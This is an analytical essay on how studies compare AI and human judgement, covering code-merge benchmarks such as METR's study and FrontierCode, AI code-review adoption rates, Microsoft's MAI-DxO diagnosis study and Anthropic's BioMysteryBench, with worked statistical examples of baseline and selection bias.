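| pytest | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| scikit-learn | −12.1 | 10.0 |

The overall difference is significant only at the 10% level, and it mostly disappears without GPT-5 (second row). The gap in scikit-learn seems to have been shrinking. METR calls its evidence on the trend weak, and the study does not show that AI code is falling further behind its test scores.

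The same caution applies to METR's estimates of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes in half of its attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and eight minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. The difference is large, but both estimates are imprecise because most of the tasks take people a similar amount of time.

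### FrontierCode

METR's method is slow to repeat for each new model because a maintainer must read every change. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company behind the AI coding agent Devin, instead has maintainers write down in advance what they would accept. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from 36 projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

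Some of the maintainers' criteria are blockers, meaning that the maintainers wouldn't merge a change that failed one. Others, such as readability, only affect the score. Programs check most of the criteria that they can, including whether the agent changed files it had no reason to touch and whether the tests it wrote fail on the old, faulty code. Language models grade qualities that a program can't measure.

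In one task, the agent has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. Users would see the same text, but if somebody later changed where the function sends its warnings, the remaining lines would still go to the old place. The maintainer made this a blocker. No test run today could show that the maintainer is right, because the harm depends on a later change that may never be made.

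On FrontierCode, a solution that fails any blocker scores zero and any other solution earns a weighted share of the available points, so the score is not a merge rate. A model that clears the blockers on 60% of tasks and earns 75% of the points on those tasks scores 45%.

In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks but only 13.4% on the hardest 50. Solutions to real open-source problems are often online, so a later revision also gives a score of zero to any attempt flagged for looking them up, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

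Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, made the benchmark harder again. Its solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those of version 1.1, and it has 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one part of the program and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
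|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Kimi K3 lost almost three times as many points as Opus 5.5. The models looked fairly similar on version 1.1, but much less so when the tasks were larger and left the agent to infer more of the requirements. This is some evidence that the best models are ahead in judgement as well as in writing working code, although the larger tasks also require more execution.

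Lu and colleagues give no scores for human contributors, so 45.5% can't be read as a share of human performance. There is good reason to think that people would not score 100%. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks repeatedly found subtle faults in the merged code. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in it. Some of the human work that maintainers accepted would presumably fail FrontierCode's blockers.

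Because the benchmark scores agreement with experts, an agent can also lose points for a design that is better than the maintainer's. Lu and colleagues try to limit this by having each task's author write a valid alternative solution and check that it passes, but the scoring may still penalize valid solutions the author didn't think of.

Anthropic offers a less formal comparison with human code, based on staff opinion. Many of its staff believe that the code Claude wrote for the company was still worse than human code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by June 2026, and the company expected it to be better within a year. The staff knew which code was Claude's, and their employer sells Claude. Their opinions still fit METR's result reasonably well, because the newest model in that study dates from the period when the staff also thought Claude's code was worse. Engineers at Anthropic also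 correct Claude's work along the way, while the models in METR's study received no such corrections.

### Why merge rates on GitHub conflict

It is much easier to count how many AI-written pull requests projects have merged. Researchers have plenty of data, since OpenAI's Codex agent alone opened more than 400,000 pull requests in under two months. But merge rates depend heavily on which pull requests they include.

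Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined pull requests by AI agents that had received comments but no formal approval or refusal. When all the comments came from people, projects merged 804 of 1,176 pull requests, or 68.4%. (METR's similar figure of 68% was for human-written code.) When all the comments came from automated reviewers, projects merged 127 of 281, or 45.2%. Excluding the many pull requests that were still open raises these rates to 76% and 56%. Merge rates for AI-written code in this one dataset therefore range from 45% to 76%.

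Merge rates differ between studies partly because projects merge some code without a real review. A merge rate counts these merges as successes, although nobody may have judged the code. Chowdhury and colleagues cite an industry report by Qodo, which sells review tools, in which 80% of pull requests received no human comments when an AI reviewer was switched on. Someone may have read the code and had nothing to say, but the records would look the same if they had approved it without reading it. Chowdhury and colleagues counted only pull requests with at least one review comment, so their study measures something different from one that counted all pull requests.

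Projects also have different standards. The sole owner of a hobby project may merge whatever an agent produces, while the maintainers of a widely used library refuse most of what strangers send. If agents work mainly on hobby projects and people on widely used libraries, the agents will have the higher merge rate even if their code is worse.

Differences in difficulty can have the same effect. Chowdhury and colleagues describe earlier research which found that agents' pull requests often do maintenance work, such as tidying code, writing documentation and adding tests. In this invented example, people and agents each submit 1,000 changes.

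| | Human changes merged | AI changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes | 270 of 300 (90%) | 680 of 800 (85%) |
| Difficult changes | 350 of 700 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| All changes | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 760 of 1,000 (76%) |

People do better on both simple and difficult changes, but the agents are 14 points ahead overall because most of their changes are simple.

GitHub reviewers can usually see who wrote the code, and agents often submit under their own account names. A maintainer who distrusts AI may refuse a change they would have accepted from a colleague, and one who is enthusiastic about AI may do the opposite. Some people also submit AI-written code under their own names, so the "human" group contains an unknown amount of AI work.

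METR's study avoids all four problems. The maintainers reviewed every change that passed the tests, human and AI changes addressed the same problems in the same projects, and nobody told the maintainers who had written each change. But the study was less realistic, because contributors could not respond to comments, and smaller, with a sample of hundreds instead of hundreds of thousands.

### How often programmers adopt reviewers' suggestions

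None of these results shows whether AI is a good reviewer. The largest comparison of AI and human reviewers is *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Each began with a comment on a particular piece of changed code, written by either a person or one of 16 AI reviewers, including CodeRabbit, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code.

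Reviewers on GitHub can suggest replacement code in a comment, and the programmer can adopt it directly. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted if the programmer changed the same line, the new version was closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change was still there when the project merged the pull request. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two.

| | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
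|---|---|---|
| Suggestions with replacement code | 88,011 | 25,673 |
| Adoption rate | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Suggestions adopted | about 14,600 | about 14,500 |
| Suggestions not adopted | about 73,400 | about 11,200 |

The AI reviewers had a far lower adoption rate than the human reviewers, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that human oversight remains critical. But both groups contributed almost exactly the same number of adopted suggestions. The AI reviewers made many more suggestions overall, so programmers had to read or ignore about five unadopted suggestions for every one they adopted, compared with less than one for human reviewers.

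The totals differ much more for defects. The AI reviewers made 33,019 suggestions, and programmers adopted 16.7% of them, or about 5,500. Human reviewers made 616, of which programmers adopted 53.7%, or about 330. These figures include only comments with replacement code, and people often describe a fault and leave the programmer to write the repair, so the figures don't show that AI found 17 times as many defects. A language model also sorted the comments into types, so some may be misclassified. Still, judging the AI reviewers by the 16.7% alone would overlook several thousand repairs that programmers thought worth making.

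The gap between human and AI reviewers is smaller on a broader measure that includes comments without replacement code. When people reviewed human-written code, the first round of comments led to a related change in 47.6% of conversations, compared with 24.5% for AI reviewers. The human rate was about twice the AI rate on this measure, but more than three times the AI rate on the measure based on suggestions.

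Human reviewers also contribute in ways that neither measure captures well. About 31% of their comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the programmer was removing something. Over 95% of the AI reviewers' comments pointed out defects or proposed improvements. A question can expose a bad design without leading to an edit on that line, and sometimes the best result of a review is for the programmer to abandon the change.

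Programmers adopted human suggestions most often when the suggestions passed on knowledge of the project, such as the new name of a class (a reusable unit of code). They adopted 75.8% of these. AI reviewers rarely made such suggestions, perhaps because they had less access to the project's history. Part of the difference between people and AI may therefore come from information that only the people had.

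### Adoption is not correctness

A programmer can reject a correct suggestion or adopt a wrong one. Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply and sorted them by why they were not adopted. The results give some idea of how often correct suggestions go unadopted.

| What happened to the suggestion | Share |
|---|---|
| It was wrong or would have broken the code | 28.7% |
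| The programmer fixed the problem another way | 24.0% |
| It was unnecessary, or the code already dealt with the problem | 16.4% |
| The programmer said the problem was fixed, but no matching change turned up | 11.2% |
| The programmer preferred another approach or style | 10.2% |
| The programmer left it for later | 8.5% |
| Unclear | 1.0% |

The suggestion was wrong or unnecessary in 45% of cases, which is a serious weakness. In 44%, the programmer fixed the problem differently, said that it was fixed or put it off. These programmers seem to have agreed that the AI reviewer had found a real problem, but the adoption rate counts these suggestions as failures.

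If the same proportions held for every unadopted suggestion, the AI reviewers would have been right about the problem in roughly 53% of all their suggestions, instead of 16.6%. That estimate is probably too high, because at least 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers started got no reply, and programmers may be more likely to answer a comment that has some merit. The human reviewers' figure would also rise above 56.5% if they got credit for problems that programmers fixed in another way. Still, the calculation shows how much the result depends on whether a study scores the diagnosis or the proposed repair.

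Adoption rates can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose one reviewer suggests clearer variable names, and another warns that a rare sequence of events will delete a customer's data. The programmer adopts every new name and dismisses the warning as far-fetched, but a year later the data is deleted as the reviewer warned. The second reviewer found the more serious problem but has an adoption rate of zero, compared with 100% for the first.

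Human reviewers also have more authority than bots. A programmer who ignores a maintainer may never get the change merged, but can usually ignore a bot without consequence. In the data that Chowdhury and colleagues used, the AI-written pull requests that only automated reviewers looked at received comments but never an approval or a formal request for changes. Some human suggestions were surely adopted because the reviewer controlled the merge. We can't tell how much of the 40-point gap comes from this without an experiment that hides who made each suggestion.

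A suggestion counts as adopted only if its pull request is merged, so even good suggestions on abandoned pull requests count as unadopted. This adds another imbalance, because bots typically comment on every pull request they receive, while people can focus on those that look likely to be merged.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how adopted suggestions changed the code. AI suggestions added about 0.24 lines on average, compared with 0.09 for human ones, and made the code slightly more complex, whereas human suggestions made it slightly simpler. They warn that AI suggestions could therefore make code harder to maintain. The difference could also reflect the purpose of the suggestions. Nearly 38% of the AI suggestions dealt with defects, compared with about 2% of the human ones, and repairing a defect often means adding a check for a case that the programmer forgot.

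GitHub does not record which version of an AI reviewer wrote a comment, so the 16.6% is an average across versions of products that were changing quickly. The data end in November 2025, so all of those versions are now at least a year old.

### Signal and noise in automated reviews

A reviewer who makes many useless comments does harm even if some of the others are valuable, because programmers stop reading. Chowdhury and colleagues took the 98 abandoned pull requests on which only automated reviewers had commented, and calculated a "signal ratio" for each, which is the share of comments that raised an important matter, such as a crash, a security hole or slow performance. The ratio was 30% or lower in 60.2% of the pull requests, and 12 of the 13 automated reviewers averaged below 60%.

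Chowdhury and colleagues searched comments for keywords and then checked the matches by hand. A comment such as "the total is wrong when the list is empty" describes a real bug, but it might contain none of the keywords and so be counted as noise. The 13 reviewers are also a mixed group. The one with the most pull requests, 36 of the 98, was GitHub's Advanced Security, a security scanner, which has little in common with a language model that reads a change and comments on its design.

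The bigger difficulty is that the study lacks comparison groups. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that noisy comments contribute substantially to abandonment, although they acknowledge that correlation isn't causation. To support this conclusion, they would need the signal ratio for merged pull requests. If it was equally low there, noise would not explain why the others were abandoned. To compare AI with people, they would also need to score human comments in the same way. Many of those would be questions or polite remarks, which might score low because they contain few words about crashes.

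Worse reviewing is only one possible explanation for the lower merge rate after automated review (45.2% compared with 68.4%). Maintainers may have left a pull request to the bots because they had no interest in it. A good reviewer can also lower the merge rate by finding real faults in code that should not be merged. To tell good reviewing from bad, researchers need to know which changes were faulty.

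### What Anthropic's finding leaves uncounted

Anthropic's retrospective analysis comes closer, because it starts from bugs known to be real, those behind past incidents on claude.ai. It found that an automated Claude review would have caught about a third of them. This doesn't show that Claude is the better reviewer, because the analysis leaves out the bugs that people caught in time. Every bug it includes had got past the people involved, so the human score is zero by construction, and any reviewer who caught even one would beat it.

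Suppose that 300 serious bugs came up for review, that people caught 240 of them and that the other 60 caused incidents. Claude would have caught 20 of the 60. How it compares with people depends on how many of the 240 it would also have caught, and Anthropic's finding is consistent with any number.

| | Weak AI reviewer | Strong AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Catches among the 60 bugs that people missed | 20 | 20 |
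| Catches among the 240 bugs that people caught | 80 | 230 |
| Total for the AI | 100 of 300 | 250 of 300 |
| Total for people | 240 of 300 | 240 of 300 |

The AI is better than people at finding bugs only if it misses fewer than 20 of the bugs they caught. The comparison depends on the bugs that one side caught and the other missed, and Anthropic has reported only those that the AI caught. Even a weak AI reviewer, one that missed far more than 20, would be worth using alongside people because it would prevent 20 incidents, but it would be a disastrous replacement for them.

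The bugs that human reviewers caught can be recovered from the pull requests, which usually preserve the code as the programmer first submitted it, the reviewer's objection and the repair that followed. Someone could run the AI reviewer on those first versions, with the human comments hidden, and count how many of the same bugs it finds.

False alarms need counting as well, because a reviewer that objected to every change would catch every bug. Suppose the 300 bugs were spread over 30,000 changes, with one bug in each faulty change. If the AI wrongly flagged 1% of the 29,700 sound changes, engineers would have to dismiss about 300 false alarms to prevent 20 more incidents, or 15 per incident. If it flagged 10%, they would have to dismiss about 150 per incident. At ten minutes each, those 150 would take 25 hours, which might be worthwhile to prevent a serious outage but not a trivial one.

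The maintainers in METR's study refused 32% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and some of those refusals were presumably false alarms. A fair comparison would therefore count, for both the AI and the people, the real bugs they caught and the sound changes they objected to. If the AI catches more bugs but also raises more false alarms, it may just object more readily, like the models in SoundnessBench whose approval rates swung with their instructions.

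Anyone counting the bugs an AI reviewer would have caught also has to decide what qualifies as a catch. A person who already knows about the bug may count a vague warning that would have meant nothing to the engineer at the time. Even a clear warning prevents an incident only if somebody acts on it. In the open-source projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, programmers adopted only about one in six of the AI reviewers' suggestions, so a bug that an AI reviewer would have flagged might well have reached users anyway.

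## Choosing the people to compare with

An AI can judge better than the average practitioner and worse than the best one, so whether it exceeds human judgement can depend on which people it is compared with. Wen and colleagues' AI, for example, was well ahead of the researchers' majority vote but almost level with the best researcher on each topic.

| Human baseline | Question it helps to answer |
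|---|---|
| A typical practitioner | Would the AI improve on the judgement most people get now? |
| A specialist | Could it replace the person who gets the hard cases? |
| The best of several people | Is it better than very good human judgement? |
| A team | Should an organisation change how it decides? |
| A person using AI | Does a person still add anything? |

Specialist and team baselines can be hard to set up. A specialist has expertise in only part of a broad test and is close to an amateur on the rest. A team can pool its members' separate answers or send each case to the member who knows most about it. Only the second method brings in a range of knowledge that no single member has.

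### How much taking the best adds

If skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the better of two people recruited at random is on average 0.56 standard deviations more skilled than the average person. This is because the average gap between the two is 2/√π, or about 1.13 standard deviations, and the better one is half that gap above their midpoint. The best recruit's advantage grows as a study recruits more people, but more and more slowly.

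| People recruited | Average skill of the best one | Share of people below that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 80% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 88% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 94% |
| 21 | 1.89 | 97% |

An AI one standard deviation above the human average would usually beat the best of two people and lose to the best of five. Two studies of that AI could therefore reach opposite conclusions just because one compared it with two people and the other with five. The best-expert baseline that Jaffe and Sherburn used in TasteVal likewise gets harder to beat as the number of experts increases.

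These figures assume that researchers can tell who is most skilled. In practice they pick the person with the highest score, who was probably lucky as well as skilled. If luck accounts for half of the variance in scores, the top scorer among five people scores 1.64 standard deviations of skill above average, but their skill is only 0.82 above. Researchers can remove this error by giving the top scorer a fresh set of cases and using only the second score. The same applies to AI, since the top scorer among 20 models probably had some luck too.

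### What a study should report about its people

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, includes a checklist for human baselines. Developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the test conditions, including the resources allowed, and any differences between the human test and the AI's. They should justify using a human score that is neither an average nor the same statistic as the model's score. This would apply to a best-of-several baseline. Developers with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

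The experience, number and pay of the people chosen can each change the result. Years of experience mean little unless people spent them making the kind of judgement being tested. If only one person does each task, nobody can tell whether a low score reflects a hard task or a weak judge. Pay affects how much care people take.

Preparation and access to reference works affect the comparison because a model has already been trained on a great deal of text about most technical subjects. A person working from memory may do worse because they lack a fact, even if their judgement is just as good. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts were paid to do some reading beforehand, which reduced this problem.

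Someone who has seen the material before may score too high because they remember the answer, while someone who has never used the test's software may score too low because they waste effort on it. A study should therefore report how familiar participants were with both, and ideally let them practise on unscored cases.

Many published baselines omit basic details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports that introduced tests for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and of those, only one stated a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution, which affects how much detail people can see. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three AI company reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard. The reports included many details inconsistently and left a few out entirely.

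### Microsoft's diagnostic system and the doctors

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients step by step. On very hard cases, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and the internet. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the method in detail. The researchers turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. Each begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the doctor or AI asks for it. Another model compares the final diagnosis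 with the published one and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment.

MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One role keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, and another argues against the leading diagnosis. But the panel isn't the main reason for the AI's lead. OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% with simple instructions and 81.9% as a panel, though the panel spent much less on tests.

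The human baseline in 2025 consisted of 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They each attempted about 36 of 56 cases and averaged 19.9%. They had no time limit but spent only 11.8 minutes per case, and they could not use search engines, AI or other online sources.

| Doctors | Doctors' score | MAI-DxO's score | Ratio |
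|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, average, no references | 20% | 85.5% (most accurate version) | 4.3 |
| 2025, best of 21, no references | 41% | 85.5% | 2.1 |
| 2026, no references | 22% | 83% | 3.8 |
| 2026, with references | 36% | 83% | 2.3 |
| 2026, emergency cases | 47% | 80% | 1.7 |

The choice of baseline explains much of the difference between the headlines. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft advertised an accuracy for its MAI-DxO system "more than four times higher" than that of experienced physicians. After the 2026 study, KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The later figure compares MAI-DxO with doctors who could look things up, and the system itself had not become worse in any important way.

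EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that doctors scored 36% with references and 22% without. If the doctors in the two conditions were equally good, the references closed 14 points of the 61-point gap with the AI. The 36% is the better baseline, because doctors at work can consult a book. But it may overstate their diagnostic skill, because the original cases are online and a doctor who finds the published case doesn't need to diagnose it. Nori and colleagues had banned searching partly for this reason.

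Comparing MAI-DxO with a better generalist would not have changed the verdict. The best of the 21 doctors scored 41%, which probably includes some luck. That score is 21 points above the average, and a lead of that size among 21 doctors implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of nearly seven points on 36 cases, which is about a third of the variance. The best doctor's true accuracy was therefore probably nearer 34%, far below any version of MAI-DxO that could order tests.

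A team of specialists might well have changed the result. Suppose ten specialists each correctly diagnose 80% of cases in their own field and 15% in the other nine. On a test that covers all ten fields equally, each would score about 22%, close to what Microsoft's generalists scored. If every case went to the right specialist, the team would score 80%. But choosing the specialist also takes judgement, and if the team chose correctly only 70% of the time, its score would fall to about 60%.

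Microsoft did not test such a team. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that generalists would refer many of these patients, and ask whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or with whole hospitals. The journal published the diagnoses, so doctors did eventually reach them, but they had real tests and could take longer than 12 minutes.

In the simulated cases, doctors received all information as text in a chat window, which is normal for a language model but unusual for a doctor. When someone ordered a test that the published case didn't mention, the Gatekeeper generated a plausible result. These made-up results seem to have done little harm, since doctors who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses flagged only eight and found none that gave away the diagnosis. But all the patients in the 2025 cases were ill, so the simulation couldn't show how often MAI-DxO would find a disease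 that wasn't there.

A separate study, published in *Science* in April 2026, used the records of real emergency patients. *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the AI outperformed two experienced physicians while working from the same limited information they had at the time. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, scored 67% in early emergency cases, compared with about 50% to 55% for physicians.

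That lead of 12 to 17 points is much smaller than MAI-DxO's 33-point lead on emergency cases. The models, doctors and scoring all differed, so we can't attribute the difference to the real records alone. Two physicians are also too few to represent the profession. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the AI researcher Gustavo Carneiro objects that writing a second opinion, as the task required, is different from making decisions in an emergency room.

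There is strong evidence that MAI-DxO diagnoses rare diseases from text better than an individual generalist does, even one who can use references. This evidence doesn't establish that MAI-DxO is better than the specialists who would normally see these patients.

### Does the better judge make the other unnecessary?

A judge with a lower score can still catch mistakes that a better one makes, as the weak AI reviewer did in the earlier code-review example. Similarly, a doctor who scores much lower than MAI-DxO might have knowledge that the system lacks.

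The published scores don't show how often doctors are right on the cases the AI gets wrong. MAI-DxO scored 83% and the doctors 36%, so the AI fails on 17 of every 100 cases, and a doctor might be right on none of those 17 or all of them. If their errors were independent, the results would look like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 30 | 6 |
| Doctor wrong | 53 | 11 |

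Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get 89 cases right, but real doctors don't always know. Suppose a doctor sees the AI's diagnosis, corrects three of the six AI errors they could correct, and wrongly overrules the AI on five of the 53 cases where only the AI is right. Together they score 81%, which is much better than the doctor would have done alone but slightly worse than the AI would have done alone.

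A study of people and AI working together needs at least three groups: experts alone, the AI alone, and experts with the AI. Preferably, it also includes a fourth group of experts working with a human colleague.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Expert with AI against expert alone | Whether the AI helps the expert |
| Expert with AI against AI alone | Whether the expert adds anything to the AI |
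| Expert with AI against expert with a colleague | Whether the AI helps more than an ordinary second opinion |

The researchers should assign cases to the groups at random, and no expert should see the same case twice. In some of the AI-assisted cases, experts should write down an answer before they see the AI's, so the researchers can count how often they switch from a wrong answer to a right one and the reverse. In the other AI-assisted cases, experts should skip this step, because committing to an answer first may make people less willing to change it. The experts also need practice with the AI, or the study will measure how well beginners use it.

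Without these records, a high team score may show only that people copied the AI. This is plausible because the analysts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial often chose the option their agent favoured.

Microsoft's next study will involve real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to EconoTimes, patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. Keeping the assessments separate is the right way to find out which judges better and where they disagree. The researchers would have to add a group of doctors who see MAI-DxO's assessments to learn whether those doctors do better than MAI-DxO or a doctor alone.

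## How the choice of tasks can decide the result

A study can compare AI with the right people and still mislead if its tasks favour one side. Researchers seldom pick tasks at random. They pick tasks they can score, that look interesting or that somebody has already got wrong, and each of these habits can change the result.

### Anthropic's test of next steps

For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment where the researcher took a detour before the work got back on track. Anthropic showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the AI or the researcher had suggested the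 better step.

Anthropic picked 129 moments where it already knew that the researcher could have done better. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice at 51% of them, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, beat it at 64%. Because of how the moments were picked, these results don't show that AI now makes better research decisions than Anthropic's staff. Anthropic warns that the test "isn't a like-for-like comparison between model and human judgement".

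Testing an AI only on decisions that a human got wrong can make the AI look better than it is. Suppose an engineer and an AI each make the right decision 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they are compared only on the decisions the engineer got wrong, the engineer scores 0% and the AI still scores 70%. Even an AI that is right only 60% of the time overall would score 60% on those decisions, provided its errors were also independent of the engineer's.

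| Out of 1,000 decisions | AI that is right 70% of the time | AI that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer wrong, AI right | 210 of 300 | 180 of 300 |
| Engineer right, AI wrong | 210 of 700 | 280 of 700 |
| Engineer's total right | 700 | 700 |
| AI's total right | 700 | 600 |

A study that covers only the engineer's mistakes includes the first row and omits the second. In practice the AI would probably correct fewer of the mistakes than the first row shows, since a decision that misleads an engineer is often hard for an AI too.

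Anthropic also ran its test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, to check whether its judge was biased. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which is evidence that it didn't simply favour AI. This figure also gives some idea of the missing second row. Suppose that every moment in a session was either a detour or a strong move, and that Mythos Preview had the better suggestion at 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong moves. It would then have the better suggestion at most moments only if more than two thirds of them were detours.

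This calculation is a little unfair to the model, because a suggestion that only matched a strong move presumably didn't count as better. But Anthropic's researchers surely don't go wrong at two out of three moments, so the study gives no reason to think that Mythos Preview chose better next steps overall than they did.

The judge's hindsight makes both figures harder to interpret. The judge knew where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion. At a detour, this favoured the model, because the judge was comparing a choice that had disappointed with an untested idea, and Si and colleagues found that untested ideas often look better than they turn out to be. At the strong moments, hindsight favoured the researcher, whose choice was known to have worked.

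The study is better evidence of progress between models, which is how Anthropic mainly uses it. All the models were tested on the same moments, and Mythos Preview won about 17 more of them than Opus 4.5, a difference that chance would seldom produce. However, the researchers were working with a Claude model of early 2026, perhaps Opus 4.5 itself in some sessions. If so, the test included some detours that Opus 4.5 had already failed to prevent, which would bias the comparison against it.

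### Sampling decisions without favouring either side

The most direct remedy is to choose decisions at random, before anyone checks how they turned out. Researchers could, for example, take one from every hour of work. Many would be routine, and the human and the AI would make the same choice, so the sample would need to be much larger than 129.

An easier remedy is to add an equal number of the AI's mistakes. Anthropic could find sessions in which Claude chose the wrong direction, show researchers the work up to that choice, and ask what they would have done. In the example above, the weaker AI corrects 60% of the engineer's mistakes (180 of 300), but the engineer corrects 70% of the AI's (280 of 400), so the engineer is better.

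This works even if the two sides' errors are not independent. Let *a* be the number of decisions that only the AI got right, *b* the number that only the engineer got right and *c* the number that both got wrong. The AI corrects *a*/(*a* + *c*) of the engineer's mistakes, and the engineer corrects *b*/(*b* + *c*) of the AI's. If *c* is not zero, the first fraction is larger exactly when *a* is larger than *b*, which is when the AI is right more often overall. But the researchers need a representative sample of each side's mistakes, not just the most memorable ones.

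Selecting only the AI's mistakes would be just as misleading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, gives several examples of failures to illustrate why the model couldn't replace Anthropic's researchers, a conclusion the company based on extensive daily use. Staff found the examples by searching internal reports of problems with Claude. In one, the model gave two confident and contradictory accounts of what Anthropic's own programming interface would accept, when a single test would have settled the question. Such examples help readers understand how the model fails, but they can't show that it fails more often than people do, because nobody searched for the researchers' mistakes in the same way.

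### BioMysteryBench

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 99 questions about real biological data. The questions are sorted by whether people could answer them, which makes the effect of task selection unusually easy to see. One question is which gene researchers had disabled in a set of samples, and another is which samples came from a given individual's mother and father. The model can install software and consult public databases, and it is graded only on its final answer. The work takes a good deal of execution, but the model also has to decide which analyses to run and which results to trust.

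The answers come from known facts about the samples rather than a scientist's interpretation, so a model can be right where every expert is wrong. Each author also had to show that the data contained the signal needed to answer the question, although finding that signal from scratch might be much harder than confirming it is there.

Up to five experts tried each question. Anthropic calls the 76 questions that at least one expert solved "human-solvable". No expert solved the other 23. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* gives Mythos Preview's exact scores on the two groups, averaged over five attempts at each question. The last column of the table combines the two scores.

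| | Solved by at least one expert | Solved by no expert | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 76 | 23 | 99 |
| Share solved by at least one expert | 100% | 0% | 77% |
| Mythos Preview | 82.6% | 29.6% | 70% |

Neither group of tasks alone can show whether the AI is better than the experts. The panel has a perfect score on the first group by definition, so the AI can at best tie. A single success puts the AI ahead on the second, where the panel's score is zero. Anthropic's statement that the model outperforms panels of five experts on some hard tasks is true, but the panels also outperform the model on some of the 76 tasks.

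The last column doesn't have this problem, but its human baseline counts the panel as right whenever any member was right, while a real team would have to work out which member to believe. The average expert working alone must have scored less than 77%, unless everyone who tried a solvable question solved it. If five people tried every question and only one solved each of the 76, the average would be 15%. We can't tell from the split into two groups where between 15% and 77% the average lies.

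Later models have made this uncertainty less important. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had removed three questions from the first group and six from the second after outside feedback, which leaves 73 and 17. The experts' combined score on those 90 questions is 81.1%. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) reports an outside run of the benchmark from November, in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 also scored 81.1%. The published error counts fit a set of 90 questions. One attempt by the best model therefore scores about as well as a group of up to five experts that gets credit for a question if any one of them answers it correctly. If the experts had enough time and made a serious effort, the best models are almost certainly better than the average expert on these questions.

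Models are less good at recognising their own failures. Vals AI found that when models were wrong, they overwhelmingly answered confidently instead of expressing doubt.

### What it means that no expert solved a question

A question can end up in the unsolved group because it is very hard, because the experts were unlucky or unsuited to it, or because the question is flawed.

Luck could account for many of the questions that no expert solved. Suppose all 99 questions were equally hard and each expert had a 25% chance of solving any of them. The chance that all five experts would fail a given question is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, so the panel would leave about 23 questions unsolved. An AI as good as one expert would solve about a quarter of those, not far below Mythos Preview's 30%. A 30% success rate on questions that no expert solved is therefore not enough to show that a model is better than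 an expert.

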